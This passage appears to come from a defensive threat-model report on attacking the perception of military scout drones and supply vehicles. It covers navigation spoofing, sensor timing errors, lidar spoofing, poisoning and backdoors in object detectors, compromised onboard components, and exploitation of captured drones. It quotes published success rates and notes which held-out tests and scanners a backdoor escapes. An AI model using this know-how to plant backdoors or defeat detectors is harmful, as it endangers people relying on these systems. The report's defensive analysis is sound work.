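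Attackers tend to jam the scout drone's control link and spoof its navigation, often at the same time. If the drone loses its link and flies home along the stored route, the false position will lead it off course.

### Sensor clocks 0.2 seconds apart

Software that combines sensors matches their frames by time stamp. Suppose the clocks of a ground vehicle's camera and lidar differ by 0.2 seconds. At 20 km/h the vehicle travels 5.6 metres per second, so the lidar's points end up about 1.1 metres from where they belong. If the vehicle is also turning at 30 degrees a second, it turns 6 degrees in that time. For an object 50 metres away, that is an error of

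50 × 6 × π/180 ≈ 5.2 metres

which is enough to move a person from the edge of the track into the middle, or the reverse. Rough ground adds a vertical error. If the vehicle's nose drops at 20 degrees a second in a rut, the same object is 3.5 metres too high or too low.

If the software joins detections that lie within 2 metres of each other, it tolerates the first error but not the second. With the second error, it treats the camera and lidar detections of one person as separate objects. A system that reports objects only when both sensors agree then misses the person, and one that accepts either sensor reports two people.

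An attacker can cause such errors by faking satellite time if one sensor takes its time from the receiver while the other uses the computer's clock. Flooding a sensor with data can also delay its output. Zhang and colleagues tested a one-second lidar delay on recorded scenes, and the detector, which is known to be sensitive to such delays, missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. With a correct time stamp, the software can recognise an old frame and discard it or correct for the vehicle's movement, but a wrong clock makes the old frame look new.

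### What disagreement between sensors reveals

| Attack | What the other sensors show | Does disagreement expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light blinds the camera | Lidar and radar still detect objects | Yes, and the image is visibly saturated |
| False object in the lidar data | The camera shows an empty track | Usually, in good light |
| False lidar points in line with a real object | The camera confirms an object in that direction | Often not |
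| Object missing from the lidar data | The camera still detects it | Yes, but not in darkness or smoke |
| False satellite position | Camera and lidar agree about the object | No |
| Clock error | Each sensor puts the object in a different place | It shows a fault, but neither sensor's measurement is false |

The third row describes an attack that Gupta and Passerone report from earlier research. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points in front of or behind a real car still fit the camera image if they are on the same line of sight. A system that combines the two sensors then places the car at the wrong distance. The researchers tested this attack against eight detection models, five of which combined camera and lidar.

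Disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. If the lidar reports a person and the camera does not, the lidar may be under attack, or the person may be standing in deep shade. Published tests offer limited guidance. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system that combines sensors. The other 55 may be weaker in practice than their success rates suggest.

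Detecting a false position requires comparing it with a measurement of the vehicle's own movement. Nagata and colleagues report that inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, exposed their lidar attack and limited the resulting error. But these sensors also accumulate errors. If the supply vehicle's inertial and wheel sensors together drift by 1 per cent of the distance travelled, then after 6 kilometres their drift would hide a satellite error of 60 metres. Recognising known landmarks would narrow that margin, unless the attacker is also feeding false points to the lidar used to detect them.

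## Access through training data, labels and suppliers

An attacker who alters training data can work from another country and needs no equipment near the vehicle. The fault reaches every vehicle that carries the model. But the attacker gives up a lot of control, and may never learn whether the developers used the altered images, whether the model learned the intended error, or when the model entered service.

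### From the photograph to the drone

The scout drone's detector depends on many people its designers have never met. The table traces an image from capture to the model on board, and then into the next model.

| Step | Who could alter something | What they could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combat flights | The enemy, who controls the scene | Paint, decoys, objects beside vehicles |
| Open image collections | Anyone who uploads images, or the host | Images and labels |
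| Labelling | The contractor's staff, or an intruder in its network | Boxes and classes |
| Synthetic images | The supplier of the digital vehicles or the image generator | Thousands of images at once, with their labels |
| Starting model | Its publisher, or someone who swaps the file | Weights, and code hidden in the file |
| Training | Library authors, a cloud provider, the developers' own staff | Anything, including the training procedure |
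| Conversion for the drone's computer | The supplier of the conversion software | How the compressed model behaves |
| Retraining | The enemy again, through what the drones film | The next model |

Synthetic images are risky because the software that generates them also writes their labels, so people may never look at either. Suppose 40,000 of the drone's 100,000 training images are synthetic, and each shows one of 40 digital trucks, all used equally often. If a supplier has altered one of the trucks, the alteration appears in 1,000 images, or 1 per cent of the training set.

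Most developers download a pretrained model rather than train a detector from scratch. The model has already learned from a large collection of everyday pictures, and the developers fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own images. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes two dangers of this practice: the model's weights may contain a backdoor, and the file may contain ordinary malicious code that runs when a developer opens it. More than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in early 2024, and others were still turning up a year later.

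Software libraries carry a similar risk. In late 2022, an attacker published a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used training library, so that installation software could download the wrong one. According to Smith and Ingram, the package collected user names and system files. Code with that kind of access to a training computer might also change the images or the training procedure.

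Developers often compress the finished model for the drone's small computer, for example by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compressing the model triggered a backdoor. A test of the uncompressed model would miss this, so testers need the compressed version that runs on the drone.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Random false labels can cause general degradation, which lowers the test scores.

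Targeted poisoning causes a model to make errors on objects the attacker chooses. If every training image of one type of army truck is labelled "car", the model learns to classify that truck as a car. A correctly labelled test set reveals the error if it includes this type of truck.

With a backdoor, the detector labels the truck a "car" only when the truck carries the trigger, such as a certain mark on its roof. *ODPure* (2026) lists three effects that a backdoor can have on a detector, which correspond to misclassification, missed detection and false detection. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which a single backdoor caused all three across an entire scene.

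### 200 images in 100,000

Suppose an attacker alters 200 of 100,000 training images, or 0.2 per cent. Each altered image shows a truck with a mark on its roof and is falsely labelled "car". The developers test the model on 5,000 images of their own, none of which contains the mark. The model finds 90 per cent of the trucks, the same share it would have found without the attack.

The problem is worse if the test images come from the same collection. A random sample of 5,000 would include about ten altered images with their false labels. If the backdoor works, the model classifies these images as "car" and the developers count those answers as correct.

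Manual inspection is more likely to catch the attack. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 random images has an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 200. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten of the altered images they see as altered, the chance of catching the attack drops to 18 per cent.

The figure of 0.2 per cent can also understate the attacker's influence. If only 2,000 of the images show trucks, the attacker has altered a tenth of the truck images the model learns from.

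### How much data an attacker has to alter

Experimental results differ widely on whether such a small share would be enough. The experiment whose detector most resembles a military one comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a patch to some images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck", so that the detector would report a truck whenever the patch was in view. These are their results for YOLOv10, a common type of detector, across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

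| Share of images altered | Attack success | F1 score on ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 95% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

These are poor results for an attacker, who would have to alter a large part of the data and would visibly damage the model. The success rates are also doubtful, because in many cases the detector mistook ordinary images for trucks as frequently as patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused these errors, rather than the patch. They also caution that their dataset is small and shows vehicles mostly from the ground.

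Other experiments needed far less altered training data. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), an attack succeeded 58 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of the data was altered, and 85 per cent of the time when 5 per cent was altered. Mean average precision on ordinary images stayed at about 55 per cent. *CIS-BA* (2025) found that the success rate stopped rising once more than 0.9 per cent of the data was altered, and results on ordinary images were again stable.

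The most worrying result for the supply vehicle is a lidar attack that leaves every training label correct. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) added the lidar returns of a small object to cars in the training scenes, and the model learned to associate that object with cars. When the same object appeared on pedestrians or cyclists, one detector reported them as cars in 73 per cent of cases, although only 0.5 per cent of the training data contained the object. Performance on ordinary scenes stayed close to normal. An enemy might achieve this by placing objects where a data-collection vehicle will pass, but Parsons and Li inserted the points into existing recordings and regard a physical attack as an open question.

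Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure success. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) retested several earlier attacks. In one, the detectors gave the false class to more than 99 per cent of the objects with the trigger, but they also reported the true class for 45 to 76 per cent of those objects. The scout drone's operator would then see one vehicle reported as both a car and a truck, which would look suspicious.

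Dunnett and colleagues also tried to make detectors miss objects. When the attacker could only alter data, the older methods succeeded on 29 to 62 per cent of objects for two of the three detectors. Altering more data did not make these methods reliable without harming the detector's ordinary performance. When the attacker also controlled the training procedure, the success rate rose to 97 to 98 per cent for all three detectors. Mean average precision on ordinary images fell by about one percentage point for two of them and by six for the third. In a separate test using photographs of real traffic signs with physical marks on them, the success rate was lower, at about 60 to 85 per cent.

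What an attacker controls therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many images they alter. On this evidence, a dishonest labelling contractor could plant a backdoor that works some of the time, while a company that trains the model or publishes the starting model could plant a reliable one.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used an ordinary T-shirt as the trigger, which made the detector miss its wearer. When a detector was fine-tuned from a backdoored model, the backdoor still worked 78 per cent of the time on average. After Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on 50 or 100 clean images, the models still missed more than 40 per cent of objects with the trigger in most cases. A project with tens of thousands of its own clean images may do better.

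### Small trucks and warm signs

Height probably gives the scout drone some protection, as it did against computed patterns. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained a backdoor with a trigger 50 pixels wide. It worked 87 per cent of the time at that size but less than 10 per cent of the time at 10 pixels. Their own attack varies the trigger's size, position and viewing angle during training to overcome this weakness, and they report clearly better results.

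The truck in the first worked example is 60 pixels long before scaling and, if it is 2.5 metres wide, about 20 pixels across. Dunnett and colleagues left out objects less than 40 pixels across because the trigger would have been too small. Their high success rates are therefore weak evidence about a truck a kilometre away. A trigger that covers the whole vehicle, such as a paint scheme, would be easier for the drone's camera to resolve.

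Attackers can also use training data to plant a backdoor in an infrared detector. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) hid cars from a thermal detector with an electrically heated sign. The heater cost less than five dollars, and the attacker could switch the backdoor on or off by changing the heater's temperature remotely. The attack's average success rate was above 96 per cent in tests at a traffic junction and in a car park. A person looking at the sign would notice nothing unusual. But the attacker needed altered images and labels in the training set, as well as a heater close to the vehicle.

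### Combat imagery as a shared supply

Those results all come from experiments. Military reports from 2026 show how widely armed forces now share the data such an attack would have to reach.

In March, Ukraine's defence minister offered allies the use of millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that in August Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to the data platform, Avengers AI Labs. Up to 12 British companies will train their models there without taking the data out of the protected system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, citing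 the New York Times, reports that about 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform.

This means that a fault in the archive could reach more than 40 companies, though it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned the archive. If a force buys detectors from two of these companies to compare their results, both detectors may have learned the same error.

Companies using the protected system cannot download the raw data or see the whole archive. This helps to keep the data confidential, but it also means they can't fully inspect what they train on and must rely on Ukraine's checks.

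The archive's size protects it less than one might expect. In an archive of 5 million frames, 0.5 per cent is 25,000 frames, or about 14 minutes of video at 30 frames a second. If the developers keep only one frame per second, 25,000 frames represent about seven hours of video, which a few dozen flights over the same prepared vehicles could supply.

Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage for training. People cannot check a collection of this size by watching it, since one person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years.

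Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that adversaries will attack data as they attack bases and ships, because armies increasingly depend on it. A system becomes more useful but also more exposed as it holds more data, especially when its owners mix secret material with public sources. The essay is about systems that help commanders make decisions. Its example is a Chinese merchant ship that US forces nearly boarded after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The example illustrates the risk of combining sources but does not show that anyone tampered with them.

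The argument probably holds for detectors too, since good combat imagery is scarce and expensive. But an intruder in an image archive might prefer to copy the files rather than alter them. The intruder could use the copies to learn which vehicles, seasons and viewing angles are rare in the detector's training data, and copying leaves no altered image for the developers to find. The threat model should therefore list theft of training data as well as its alteration.

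### Retraining on footage from the front

If a contractor's labellers start from boxes drawn by the current detector, enemy camouflage that fools the detector can lead to false labels. Suppose drones bring back 1,000 frames of trucks painted with camouflage stripes, the detector misses the truck in 400 of them, and the labellers catch only half of those misses. In the other 200 frames, the truck is labelled as background, and those frames enter a training set of 100,000.

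This is the same 0.2 per cent as in the earlier example. The labels are false, and the stripes could become a trigger, although nobody has altered a file.

Labellers can reduce the problem by marking each frame before they see the detector's boxes, which takes longer. The developers should also choose frames by time and place, because if they keep only frames in which the detector found something, labellers will never see many of the trucks it missed.

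Limiting how many images of one class can come from a single flight or location reduces the effect of a staged scene. The limit also slows the response to genuine new camouflage, which may at first appear in only one sector. A reasonable compromise is to let a person approve exceptions and record the reason.

### What the controls can and cannot catch

| Control | Can catch | Cannot catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
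| Origin records (who took an image, when and where, and who has handled it since) | Images from unknown sources | A genuine photograph of a staged scene |
| Signed datasets and models | Any change after signing | Faults already present, or a dishonest signer |
| Split labelling (two groups label the same images independently) | False labels from one group | Correct labels on a prepared scene, or errors that both groups copy from the same detector |
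| Automatic screening of images | Conspicuous patches added to the files | Small patches, and probably everyday objects |
| Held-out checks (test images that no supplier has seen) | General degradation, and targeted errors on objects in the test set | A backdoor whose trigger is absent |
| Scanning the finished model | Some types of backdoor | Types for which the scanner was not designed |

Records of where training data came from are most useful after someone finds a problem. If 200 altered images all came from one contractor in one week, the developers can remove that week's work and retrain. Without the records, they have to search the whole dataset or discard it.

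Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures for downloaded models, settings that stop hidden code from running, and tests in an isolated environment. A valid signature is not evidence that the publisher trained the model honestly or used clean data.

Labelling everything twice roughly doubles the cost, so a project may give the second group only a sample. A random 10 per cent sample would contain about 20 of the 200 false labels. If honest labellers disagree about 3 per cent of images, it would also contain roughly 300 ordinary disagreements. Sorting the disagreements by class and contractor helps, because one contractor would rarely label 20 trucks as cars by chance.

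Liezenga and colleagues developed screening software that compresses each image, reconstructs it and flags areas it reconstructs poorly. Given one altered and one clean picture from their military dataset, it rated the altered one more suspicious 94 per cent of the time. In a test on everyday photographs 320 pixels wide, it did little better than guessing when the patch was 15 pixels wide or smaller. It also needs a small set of images known to be clean. The team used 99, few enough for a person to check by hand. They do not expect the software to work well against attacks without a patch.

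Scanners that search a finished model for backdoors also have limitations. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, one existing scanner works only when the attack turns one specific class into another, and a second works only on detectors that first propose regions and then classify them.

Checks can continue during operations. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a team made up of ground vehicles, an AI model and a human analyst, and gave each member occasional test tasks to find out which had been compromised. Under heavy attack, the team completed about 80 per cent of its missions according to the paper's summary, but 60 per cent according to its introduction. Such tests can expose a model that has become generally unreliable, but they reveal a backdoor only if a test image contains the trigger.

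If the model fails, DASH retrains it on trusted data with verified software. A real project can do this only if it has kept such data and a trusted starting model where the suspect suppliers could not reach them. It should also keep the last trusted detector, which may not recognise the enemy's newest vehicles but can be used in flight while the developers prepare a replacement.

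## Access inside the vehicle and through captured vehicles

A detector trained on clean data can still give wrong results if something else on board alters its images, threshold or output. Getting into the vehicle's systems is the hard part, but an attacker who does so can work directly with the data, so rain, distance and print quality no longer matter.

An insider can be a person, such as a technician, or a component, such as a camera module that arrives from its supplier with hidden software. Designers were slow to consider insiders. *DoD Comprehensive Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Smart Device Ground Control Station Threat* (Mansfield, Eveleigh and colleagues, 2015) reviewed earlier threat models for a US project that controlled drones from phones and tablets. All but one of those models covered only attackers from outside.

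### One compromised component on a THeMIS vehicle

The best public experiment on compromised components comes from FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute. Kaasen, Grov and colleagues presented it in *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles* at the military communications conference MILCOM in 2022. They assumed that an adversary had compromised one component before the mission and tested what that component could do to the rest of the vehicle, but did not study how the adversary got in. They made this assumption because compromised supply chains keep coming to light, and controls at the edge of a network do little against an attacker who is already inside.

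The vehicle was a THeMIS, a tracked ground robot made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. One computer, which only the manufacturer can configure, controls the motors and brakes. A second runs the cameras, the lidar and the autonomous driving software that FFI had added. The programs communicate through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework in which programs publish messages on named channels and receive every message on the channels they subscribe to. This makes it easy to add a sensor, but a subscriber generally acts on a message without checking whether the sender was authorised to send it.

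The team tried each attack in a simulator first, because some could damage the vehicle. For the real tests, they connected an extra computer to the internal network to act as the compromised component.

| Target | Effect in simulation | Effect on the vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network capacity | Vehicle uncontrollable until the attack ended | Operator's video froze on the last frame and telemetry disappeared |
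| Generator | High-voltage system switched off, and the generator later stuck while warming up | Generator shut down and restarted repeatedly |
| Emergency stop | Vehicle stopped | Vehicle stopped at once and needed a specific command to resume |
| Brakes | Brakes engaged or released | Vehicle stopped at once, and the attack could also release the brakes |

The video and telemetry returned when the network attack ended, but side effects of the tests forced the team to restart the system. The team stopped the generator attack before it could damage anything.

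Flooding the vehicle with ordinary robot messages did not take any control away from the operator. The vehicle's lights went on and off, so the messages were arriving, and the team found no obvious reason why the attack failed. The manufacturer's software ignored all drive commands while the brakes were on, which ruled out the team's suspicion that the motors might damage themselves by pulling against brakes that an attacker had engaged.

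A more serious limitation is that the vehicle's message security was off. FFI's sensors and driving software used ROS 1, which sends messages unencrypted. The newer ROS 2 can authenticate programs, restrict which channels they use and encrypt their messages, but the team could not activate these functions in Milrem's software. If they had been on, the extra computer could not simply have joined the network. Kaasen and colleagues argue that this protection would hardly hinder a component that belongs to the vehicle, because it would already hold the necessary keys, but they had not yet tested this. Their argument is convincing for the channels that a component needs for its work but weaker for the others, since well-chosen access rules should stop a lighting controller from sending brake commands.

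Official support for ROS 1 ended in May 2025, so new projects have good reason to use ROS 2 throughout. But ROS 2 leaves its security functions off until developers enable them, so an assessor has to check the settings on the finished vehicle. Encryption and authentication also add delay, and the FFI team warns that some critical messages may not tolerate it.

The team also trained software to recognise their attacks. A simple classifier missed less than 1 per cent of the malicious data packets and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the harmless ones. This is another base-rate problem, because around 95 per cent of the recorded packets were malicious, while on a real vehicle nearly all are harmless. If the network carries 1,000 harmless packets a second, a modest figure chosen for illustration, the classifier raises about 50 false alarms every second. The researchers expect more realistic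 traffic to weaken their results considerably.

### From false brake commands to false objects

The FFI team attacked power, brakes and communication, but not the lists of detected objects. Those lists would have the same weakness wherever a planner accepts them from a channel without checking the sender. A component with permission to publish on that channel could add a nonexistent person to the list, and the supply vehicle would halt. Hiding a real person is harder, because the genuine message still reaches the planner unless it passes through the compromised component first.

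What an attacker can achieve thus depends on which component they hold. The supply vehicle compares the camera's list of objects with the lidar's, and this comparison catches some of the possibilities:

| Compromised component | What it could do | Does the comparison catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera software | Repeat old frames or alter new ones | Yes, if the lidar's detector finds the object |
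| Camera's detector | Leave out a person, or add one | Usually |
| Program that compares the lists | Drop or add an object afterwards | No |
| Component with no need for perception data | Add false objects, if access rules permit it | Only if it adds them before the comparison |
| Radio | Freeze or delay the operator's picture | No |

The third row deserves the most attention in a design review. Designers tend to add sensors to make perception more robust, but all the sensors' results pass through one program, so extra sensors don't protect against an attacker who controls that program.

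The frozen picture in the FFI test is also a perception problem. A still image of an empty forest track looks just like live video of one, and the depot's operator is watching four vehicles. During a ten-second freeze, the supply vehicle travels 28 metres at 10 km/h, and the operator cannot see whether somebody has stepped onto the track. A running clock in the picture would reveal the freeze. The vehicle should also detect the lost connection, because the operator's warning may never reach it.

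An attacker who can trigger the emergency stop doesn't have to deceive the perception system. The vehicle halts as it would for a false obstacle, and jamming can again prevent the operator from helping. Designers can hardly remove the emergency stop, so the threat model has to treat the right to trigger it as an asset to protect.

### Updates and the maintenance laptop

Each update gives an attacker an opportunity to change a vehicle's weights, thresholds or software. If one laptop updates thirty scout drones, malicious software on that laptop can reach the whole fleet within one update cycle. Signing the weights file does not protect thresholds stored in a separate, unsigned file.

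A less obvious attack is to reload an old release. Suppose an enemy's paint fooled version 1 of the detector, and the developers fixed this in version 2. Version 1 still has a valid signature, so unless the drone refuses older versions, anyone with access to the laptop can reload it and the paint will work again.

This makes it harder to plan a response to new camouflage. Frequent updates shorten the time an enemy pattern works, but each update also gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the system, and a team rushing to counter a new pattern will be tempted to skip checks. The threat model should cover urgent updates as well as routine ones.

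The threat model should also cover vehicles that return after being out of contact. If the supply vehicle stands in the forest for three hours without a radio link, an enemy could open it, copy its storage, add a device and leave. The maintenance team would then connect that vehicle to the same laptop it uses for all the others.

### A faint pattern in the image stream

An attacker who can alter the images between camera and detector may prefer to leave the software untouched, so that a check of the files finds nothing wrong. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO tested such an attack on a vehicle detector in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They computed a single pattern that covers the whole image and makes the detector miss every object. The pattern changed each pixel by no more than about 3 per cent of the brightness range. An untrained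 viewer would probably overlook it, though the researchers think a trained operator might not.

The experiment used a public video collection showing seven types of military vehicle, plus a pickup truck and an SUV, driving in circles at distances of 1 to 4.5 kilometres. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 design trained on the same collection. A faint pattern cut its recall in daytime thermal images from 0.70 to 0.04. An even fainter pattern cut mean average precision (mAP) from 0.59 to 0.16, but the detector still found 37 per cent of the vehicles.

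The pattern also worked at distances and on vehicle types for which the team had not computed it. According to the paper's abstract, the median reduction in mAP was over 95 per cent in both cases. The detailed results support this for vehicle types, as a pattern computed on two vehicles cut mAP by 94 to 100 per cent on the other seven, with a median of 97. The results for distances are somewhat weaker. A pattern computed at 1.5 kilometres cut mAP by 78 to 100 per cent at the other seven distances, with a median of 90. The 100 per cent cut at 4.5 kilometres means little, because the detector's mAP there was only 0.10 without any attack.

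Random noise of the same strength reduced mAP by less than 1 per cent, and a shuffled version of the pattern reduced it by 16 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from the computed design, unlike in Woo and Lee's test, where a random patch on car roofs caused much of the loss.

The team repeated the experiment with night-time thermal images and with an ordinary camera, training a separate detector for each. Then they applied each pattern to the other two. These are the average reductions in mAP:

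| Pattern computed for | Thermal, day | Thermal, night | Ordinary camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermal, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Thermal, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Ordinary camera | 7% | 2% | 75% |

A pattern made for one sensor is much less useful against another. The scout drone reports a truck when either its camera or its infrared imager detects it, so to hide the truck an attacker would need two patterns and access to both image streams. If both streams run through one computer, access to that computer gives the attacker both streams.

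The attack requires two kinds of access. The attacker needs the detector's design and parameters to build the pattern, and these might come from an insider at a partner organisation, a network intrusion, captured hardware or a publicly available model. Inserting the pattern requires access only to the images. The researchers name updates, maintenance and weak points in the supply chain as opportunities to insert it. Different people can carry out the two steps months apart. A single captured drone may be enough to build the pattern, but it doesn't give the attacker the access to other drones' image streams needed to insert it.

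van Lier and colleagues consider an attack that needs full knowledge of the model unlikely to succeed against a well-secured military system, but severe if it does. That seems a fair assessment, with one reservation. They added the pattern to recorded video with software and did not break into a real camera, so the study is evidence of what happens after an intrusion and says little about how likely one is.

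A defender can exploit weaknesses in the attack. A detector that suddenly reports nothing, not even ordinary cars, looks suspicious. The fine detail in the pattern can make compressed images larger and stands out in a frequency analysis. Software that detects objects by their movement is unaffected because it does not use this kind of learned model.

The study does not show how well such a pattern would work on newer detectors. The closest recent evidence comes from simulations by Lou and colleagues of camouflage on the vehicle itself. Two larger models trained on very broad image collections lost much less average precision than six other detectors, so newer models may be harder to fool. But Lou's team had not computed the camouflage against either of the two large models, whereas an attacker with a stolen copy of a detector would compute the pattern against that detector.

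### Captured drones on the workbench

Both sides in Ukraine take captured drones apart, and some of the results are public. In July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and one killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, reports that the drone had no antenna for contact with an operator and carried a small Nvidia computer without encryption. Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and they examined its code, which they said showed what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise.

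Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the city's defences now include plastic sheeting, propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Propane tanks are among the objects that the drone's software reportedly looked for. Neither report links the sheeting to examiners reading the drone's target list, and the defenders could have learned what to disguise by watching which objects the drones hit. There is also no measurement of whether the sheeting works.

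*Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the Russian V2U drone contained a storage drive, a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and only one satellite navigation module. Ukraine's military intelligence took the single module as a sign that the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the same agency found an infrared camera beside the Nvidia computer in a Shahed attack drone shot down in June 2025. Camouflage against ordinary cameras may therefore not be enough to hide from such a drone.

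Many people can use the results of one examination. Kyiv Post reports that the agency has published technical breakdowns and 3D models of two other Russian drones, the Lancet and the Scalpel, and identified 62 electronic components in them.

Self-destruction does not reliably prevent any of this. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a small Russian drone with automatic target tracking that came down under Ukrainian jamming. It carried a charge meant to destroy it on impact, but the operator had forgotten to arm the charge. A jet-powered Geran-3 drone ran out of fuel and landed intact in sand.

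That Geran-3 now hangs in a Ukrainian military institute described in The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026). The specialists there estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can introduce further changes after two or three. Reconstructing a technology can take years, and some chips are almost impossible to decipher without information from their manufacturers.

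These figures cover drones in general, and much of the work is on navigation and communication hardware. A detector may be quicker to exploit because it is a file, often in a common format, that runs on a computer anyone can buy. But none of these accounts states that anyone copied a detector from a captured drone and got it to run. The evidence supports assuming that an enemy can read what is on an unprotected drone, but it is weaker on how quickly the enemy can turn that into a working attack on perception.

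### What a recovered drone reveals

| Content | What the enemy learns | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | How the detector responds to any image | Computing and testing patterns without time pressure |
| Thresholds | The lowest score that leads to a report | How far a pattern has to lower the score |
| Target classes | Which objects the drone looks for | What to disguise, and what to use instead |
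| Video and logs | Where the drone flew, what it detected and what it missed | Copying camouflage that has already worked |
| Terrain images and stored route | The planned flight path and the way home | Ambushing other drones, or finding the launch site |
| Keys | How to read or imitate radio messages | Sending false reports, or following real ones |

The scout drone's video and logs may be more useful than its weights to an enemy without machine learning specialists. An enemy officer can watch the video, see a truck under a certain net, and find that the log records no detection at that moment.

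The threshold is a single number, but knowing it saves the enemy a lot of guesswork. Without it, a crew might put more nets over a truck than necessary or take the truck off the road.

Even if encryption keeps the files unreadable, an enemy who captures a working drone can still test what it recognises. They can point its camera at a truck, change the truck's paint and observe whether the drone reacts. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep the recognition software off the vehicle, as in Mancini's minehunting example.

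### From one lost drone to the whole fleet

The loss of a drone first harms confidentiality, because the enemy can obtain a copy of its detector. No detector has made an error yet, and the owner knows only that a drone is missing. The loss harms integrity later, when the enemy uses the copy to choose a pattern that hides trucks from the detector, paints its trucks with it and drives them past the other drones. The operator sees only a road with less traffic.

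How soon this could begin depends on how often drones fall into enemy hands. Suppose a unit keeps thirty scout drones in service, each flies once a day, and 2 per cent of flights end in a loss. Suppose also that one lost drone in ten reaches the enemy in readable condition. The chance per flight is then only 0.2 per cent. But the unit makes 210 flights a week, and the chance that the enemy obtains at least one readable drone is

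1 − 0.998^210 ≈ 34 per cent

After four weeks it is about 81 per cent. So the assumption that the enemy has no working copy, which designers often make at the start of a project, would hold for a few weeks at best.

Extra drones also help less when they all run a model that the enemy has copied. Suppose three drones pass over a road in turn, and each misses a given truck on 10 per cent of passes for unrelated reasons. All three miss it once in a thousand times. The enemy then paints the truck with a pattern tested on a stolen copy of the model, and the pattern hides the truck on 80 per cent of passes. If the three views are unrelated, the chance that all three drones miss the truck is 0.8^3, or 51 per cent. If the views are nearly identical, the chance approaches 80 per cent, because identical models make the same error on the same image. Sending more drones then helps mainly if they look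 from different directions or at different times of day.

Fine painted patterns blur at a distance, even when the enemy has a stolen copy of the perception model. But enemy crews can use the copy to learn at what distance their paint stops working and plan their routes accordingly.

The owner usually responds by retraining the model. The TNO results suggest that this may help. The day and night thermal detectors had the same design and starting model and differed only in the images used to fine-tune them, yet a pattern made for one lost more than half its effect on the other. However, the attacked images were different too, and night images differ from day images far more than one month's training data differ from the next. A routine update might therefore weaken a pattern much less, and the owner can only find out how much by testing the old pattern on the new model.

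### When a copy is unnecessary

An enemy without a captured drone can build patterns against some other detector and hope that they transfer. The evidence on this is very uneven:

| Pattern | Effect on the model it was computed for | Effect on other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camouflage on cars in aerial photographs (Fang and colleagues) | Average precision down 72–81% | Down roughly 64–81% |
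| Faint pattern in the image stream (van Lier and colleagues) | mAP down 75–97% | Down 2–42% |
| FlyTrap umbrellas that keep working as the drone approaches (Xie and colleagues) | 53.6% success | 4.0% success |
| FlyTrap umbrellas without this feature (Xie and colleagues) | 33.9% success | 13.1% success |

The rows in the table are not directly comparable because Fang's detectors all searched for cars in the same aerial photographs, which makes transfer easier, while the TNO detectors each worked with a different sensor or time of day. All the results are from digital tests or the researchers' own trackers, but they suggest that an attacker should expect good transfer only if the substitute resembles the target in task, sensor and training images.

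The two rows on FlyTrap point to another trade-off, because the umbrellas that worked best on the tracker they were designed for did worst on others. An attacker who doesn't know the target model has to use a more general umbrella, while one with a copy of the model can use one specialised for it. In that experiment, knowing the model made the attack roughly four times as effective.

A copy also lets the enemy discard patterns that fail before using them in the field. Suppose an enemy unit has ten trucks and ten candidate patterns, only one of which works. If the unit has a copy, it can find the working pattern in the workshop and paint all ten trucks with it. Otherwise, it paints each truck differently and only one is protected.

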